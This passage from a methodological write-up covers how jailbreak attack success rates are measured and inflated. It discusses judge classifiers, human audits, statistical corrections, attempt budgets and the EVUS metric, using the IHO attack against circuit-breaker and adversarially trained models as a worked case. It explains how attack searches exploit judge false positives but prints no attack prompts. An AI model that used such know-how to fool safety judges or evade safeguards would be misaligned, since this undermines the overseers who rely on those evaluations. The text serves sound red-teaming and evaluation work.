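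A held-out judge takes little compute, since it grades only the final replies, but it may repeat the in-loop judge's mistakes. This could happen with HarmBench's two classifiers. Mazeika and colleagues trained the test classifier over 15 rounds. In each round, they had GPT-4 label thousands of new replies and added those that the classifier labelled differently to the training examples. They trained the validation classifier on half of these examples. If GPT-4 consistently mislabelled one kind of reply, both classifiers probably learned to do the same. The classifiers also share grading rules, which appear on the validation classifier's download page, CAIS's *HarmBench Classifiers*, so an overly lenient rule would affect both.

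The earlier estimate that the test classifier repeats about half of the validation classifier's errors may be too high. It relies on a count of 51 errors, but Mazeika and colleagues also report that the validation classifier agrees with human labels 88.6% of the time, which would mean about 69 errors. The test classifier would then repeat 38% of them, still far above its overall error rate of 7%.

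A judge that took no part in the search can still inflate the success rate if it grades the replies in question badly. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) introduces an attack called Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO) and compares several judges. In that comparison, Llama Guard 3 and 4 gave high harm scores to the gibberish that circuit breakers produce, and a judge called AEGIS counted empty replies as successes. Mazeika and colleagues screen for such weaknesses with three sets of unusual replies: replies that refuse and then comply, harmless paragraphs, and replies that fulfil a different harmful request. Their test classifier was right on 93% to 98% of each set, while an earlier Llama Guard was right on only 51% of the first set.

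A held-out judge loses its independence if developers keep consulting it. Ten versions of an attack might elicit equal harm, while judging errors make their held-out attack success rates (ASRs) vary with a standard deviation of three points. A developer who publishes the highest of the ten rates would then overstate the true rate by about 4.6 points on average, even if no search used that judge's scores. HarmBench's accuracy figure has a similar weakness. Mazeika and colleagues tuned GPT-4's instructions on the same human-labelled replies that they later used to report the test classifier's 93% agreement. This reuse may be one reason the classifier did worse on JailbreakBench's examples. Developers can limit this bias by using the held-out judge once, after fixing every setting, and disclosing any earlier use.

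A judge that wasn't used in the search can still make the same errors as the judge that guided it, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* found. This is a good reason to add human labels, as Alotaibi and Ahmed propose for REPRO.

### A human audit of the same search

An audit should sample the accepted replies that produced the published rate. It should sample each target separately and spread the sample across behaviours so that the easiest cases don't dominate. Graders should see the original request and the reply, but not the attack, the target or the judge's verdict. To hide the verdict, the audit should also include rejected replies, because graders who know that the judge accepted everything they read may accept doubtful cases too readily.

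IHO's evaluation followed part of this design. One developer labelled up to 100 accepted replies for each combination of attack and target, without knowing which attack or defence was involved. The sample included at least one reply for every behaviour that had an accepted reply. But the annotator read only accepted replies, so the judge's verdict was never hidden, and nobody else checked the labels.

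One combination produced just 65 accepted replies, so the annotator read them all. They came from Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, under Inpainting, an existing attack that IHO builds on. The ASR was 36.7% according to the judge, StrongREJECT, and 11.7% according to the annotator's labels. On the 60 behaviours used for training, those rates would correspond to 22 and 7 successes.

Most audits have to use a sample. If graders confirm 70 of 100 accepted replies, the precision is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 78%. Multiplying a reported ASR of 92% by this precision gives about 64%, with a range of about 56% to 72%. Four times as many labels would roughly halve the width of that range, to between 60% and 68%. These ranges account only for chance in which replies were sampled, not for grader mistakes or the uncertainty from testing a limited number of behaviours.

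The pooled figure can't be used to compare targets. Best-of-N's false successes varied so widely between targets that applying one average to all of them could make the ranking badly wrong. If the 100 labels are split equally among four targets, the precision estimate for each target is uncertain by about 18 points in either direction.

Graders also need to sample the replies that the judge rejected. In the worked example, graders confirmed successes on 64% of behaviours. Of the other 36%, the judge accepted a harmless reply on 28% and accepted nothing on 8%. In either group, the judge may have rejected a harmful reply. If graders found such a reply for one in ten of the behaviours in that 36%, the true rate would be about 68%. The adjustment can be much larger when the reported ASR is low.

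Most rejected replies are plain refusals, so a practical compromise is to use a more lenient judge to flag doubtful rejections, then read many of those and a small random sample of the rest.

### Correcting the reported rate

The worked example used the simpler of two common corrections:

rate of confirmed successes = ASR × precision

It requires the judge's precision on the accepted replies counted in this ASR. It estimates only the successes that the search found and the judge accepted, so it leaves out harmful replies that the judge rejected.

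The other correction uses recall r and the false-positive rate f:

true rate = (ASR − f) / (r − f)

This is the earlier formula for one try per behaviour, solved for the true rate. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on correcting prevalence estimates from imperfect tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states its basic condition, that the judge must do better than chance, which means r must exceed f. The formula also assumes that r and f are the same on the labelled replies as on the replies used to compute the ASR.

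Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how uncertain the result is. If θ is the corrected rate, n the number of judged replies, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of harmless and harmful labelled replies, then:

variance ≈ [ ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)²

A judge with a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 16%, close to the rates for HarmBench's classifier in Yang Gao's test, might give a one-try ASR of 30% on 200 behaviours. The corrected rate would be 17%. If the judge's error rates are estimated from 50 harmless and 50 harmful labelled replies, the 95% interval is about 13 points either way. Using 90 harmless and 10 harmful replies narrows it to about 11 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot set first,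 then choosing the mix that gives the narrowest interval.

Either correction can be badly wrong if its error rates come from a static validation set, because precision varies with the share of harmful replies. Multiplying the 92% in the audit example by the 83.5% from Gao's mixed set gives 77%, well above the 64% from auditing the search itself. Gao recommends measuring the judge on the same data as the attack.

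The second formula is less affected by a change in the share of harmful replies. Lee and colleagues prove that it stays unbiased under the shift they consider between the labelled set and the test set. But r and f still have to be the same in both sets, and a search that favours the judge's mistakes raises f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly notes that reusing one labelled set for several models assumes that the judge behaves the same way on all of them.

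A mismatch between replies and behaviours can do even more damage. In the earlier invented example of 100 behaviours, 40 were vulnerable, and a search with 1,000 tries reported an ASR of 91.9%. Here is what each correction makes of that figure:

| Error rates used | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| Precision after one try (90%) | 83% |
| Precision of the final accepted replies (42%) | 38% |
| Recall and false-positive rate for single replies (90% and 0.2%) | 102% |
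| The same two rates for whole behaviours (100% and 86.5%) | 40% |

The single-reply rates give an impossible answer because the search had up to 1,000 chances to produce a false acceptance. Over 1,000 tries, the judge accepts at least one reply for 86.5% of the behaviours that the target never fulfils.

Behaviour-level rates solve the problem in theory, but r and f are now so close that small errors in either matter. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns of this instability. In the example, moving the false-positive rate by one point in either direction gives a corrected rate of 35% or 44%. Measuring that rate also requires knowing which behaviours the target never fulfils, so auditing the final replies is usually easier.

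*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, has the same mismatch. It measured recall by type of failure, but correcting its reported rates required recall for individual turns of a conversation. It therefore presents the corrected rates, three to six times the reported ones, as only a rough illustration.

### Budgets, fresh replies and repeated acceptances

An ASR is hard to interpret without the number of tries behind it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The first attack chose the best of 392 replies per request, while GCG had only one. With 392 independent tries, a request with a 1% chance of success would succeed at least once 98% of the time. They also sampled 50 replies from Llama 2 7B to each request, without rewording the requests, and got an ASR of 83%. The best of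 17 attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, under a different judge.

Reporting the attack success rate (ASR) at several fixed budgets, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries, makes comparisons between attacks fairer, because each attack gets the same number of chances to produce false acceptances, though it doesn't remove them. It also shows how much of the rate comes from late successes, which are more likely to be false.

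If an attack collects all its replies without stopping at an acceptance, one run can supply the whole curve. When the judge accepts k of m replies, the expected chance that a random n of them include an acceptance is:

EASR(n) = 1 − C(m − k, n) / C(m, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 5 acceptances in 512 replies, a budget of 50 gives a 40% chance of at least one acceptance. The formula treats the replies as interchangeable, so it suits resampling but not an attack whose later prompts build on earlier scores.

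A second safeguard is to save the final prompt, end the search, and draw new replies from that prompt. If the accepted reply was a fluke caused by randomness in the target or the judge, most new replies will fail. This takes only a few extra queries per behaviour. It doesn't help when the prompt reliably produces a kind of reply that the judge misreads, or when the target always gives the same answer. The rate also now measures how often this prompt makes the target fulfil a request, rather than whether the target ever does. A report should give both rates, because an attacker who can retry cares whether the target ever fulfils the request.

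The advice in *A Coin Flip for Safety* to collect several accepted replies per behaviour relies on a simple formula. If each of k replies is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is harmful is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

But the judge's mistakes often cluster by behaviour. The average precision is 22% in every column of this table:

| Accepted replies per behaviour | Same precision for every behaviour | 44% for half of behaviours, 0% for the rest | 100% for 22% of behaviours, 0% for the rest |
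|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 39% | 34% | 22% |
| 5 | 71% | 47% | 22% |
| 10 | 92% | 50% | 22% |

In the last column, the judge is wrong about either all of a behaviour's accepted replies or none of them, so collecting more replies for that behaviour does not help.

IHO's developers used this formula to correct their ASR. For each attack and target, they applied one estimated precision to all behaviours, with k as the number of accepted replies for each behaviour. This favours attacks that collect many accepted replies. Even if only 5% of accepted replies were harmful, a behaviour with 100 of them would count as 99% of a success. IHO trains its attacker to raise the judge's scores, so the corrected figure is likely to overstate IHO's ASR.

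The developers acknowledge that precision may vary between behaviours and that errors may be correlated. They also note that estimating precision from a sample biases the corrected rate downwards. Variation between behaviours biases it upwards, as the table shows, so the net direction of the bias is unclear. The full count of the 65 circuit-breaker replies did not rely on these assumptions.

### A metric that averages over budgets and thresholds

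Over six cycles, IHO's attacker model writes prompts, StrongREJECT scores the target's replies, and the attacker learns to favour the kinds of prompt that scored well. StrongREJECT also supplies the main published attack success rates, which count replies scoring above 0.8. On 40 behaviours held out from training, the rate was between 45% and 97% across eight targets, but lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised it to at least 97% for every target.

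IHO's developers object that ASR depends on the threshold, ignores severity above it, hides how many tries an attack needed, and approaches 100% at large budgets because of the judge's false positives. During development, they therefore used another metric, Expected Volume Under the Surface (EVUS). For each behaviour, it averages the expected success rate over every budget n from 1 to m and every threshold τ from 0 to 1:

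EVUS = mean over behaviours of (1/m) × Σₙ ∫₀¹ EASR(n, τ) dτ

If four replies score 0.51, 0, 0 and 0, the ASR at a threshold of 0.5 is 100% and EVUS is 0.32. If all four score 0.49, the ASR is 0% and EVUS is 0.49.

EVUS reduces the effect of a rare mistake. If a judge wrongly gives one of 512 harmless replies a perfect score, the behaviour counts as a full success in the ASR but adds only 0.50 to EVUS. More frequent mistakes can still inflate EVUS substantially. The developers calculate that if 1% of replies score 0.75 and the rest score zero, EVUS over 1,024 tries is 0.68. It would still be 0.68 if every 0.75 score were an error, because EVUS is calculated only from the judge's scores.

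They did test the metric with a different judge. HarmBench's classifier graded IHO and Inpainting on the held-out behaviours, with 512 replies each. The table gives IHO's lead over Inpainting, calculated from the published results, with EVUS multiplied by 100:

| Target | ASR lead, StrongREJECT | ASR lead, HarmBench | EVUS lead, StrongREJECT | EVUS lead, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 37 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
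| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with a harm detector | 35 | 5 | 16 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30 | 0 | 13 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 47 | 10 | 22 | 5 |
| The same with a harm detector | 37 | 5 | 25 | 13 |
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 22 | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| Llama 2 7B, continuous adversarial training | 30 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Average | 33 | 10 | 18 | 13 |

Changing the judge cuts the average ASR lead by more than two thirds and the average EVUS lead by about a quarter, which is some evidence that EVUS depends less on the choice of judge. But Inpainting already had an ASR of about 90% or more on several targets under HarmBench's classifier, which left IHO little room to improve, and EVUS has no such ceiling at those levels. On the circuit-breaker model, where IHO had plenty of room to improve, the EVUS lead fell from 22 to 5.

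No one has checked EVUS against human judgment. The annotator labeled only replies that scored above 0.8, and those labels corrected only the ASR, whereas EVUS uses scores across the whole range. The comparison with HarmBench's classifier shows how far two judges agree, but it doesn't show that EVUS is closer than ASR to the true rate of harm.

### Finding failures and estimating rates

Many red teams want examples of failures for developers to fix and don't need a failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this use to an existence proof, since one real harmful reply proves that the target can produce it. A shared judge is acceptable here if a person reads the replies it accepts, because a false alarm then wastes only review time. At a precision of 70%, that person reads about 1.4 replies for each real failure. At 22%, they read about 4.5, which is tedious but still far quicker than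 reading everything the attack produced.

This defence of the shared judge holds as long as the search resumes whenever the reader rejects a reply. A search that keeps returning to one of the judge's errors wastes queries as well as reading time.

A red team that finds no failures can't conclude that harm is rare, because its judge may be unable to recognise the failures. *Catching One in Five* makes this point about a judge that flagged nothing in a batch of conversations. Without human labels, that result puts no upper limit on the true failure rate.

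Estimating rates and ranking models or attacks are more demanding because nobody removes the false alarms before counting. A ranking can hold despite a judge's errors if they affect every entry about equally, but this has to be checked for each target and attack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each. For example, under HarmBench's classifier, IHO still ranked ahead of Inpainting on seven of the eight targets, but its 30-point lead on Llama 3 8B became a tie.
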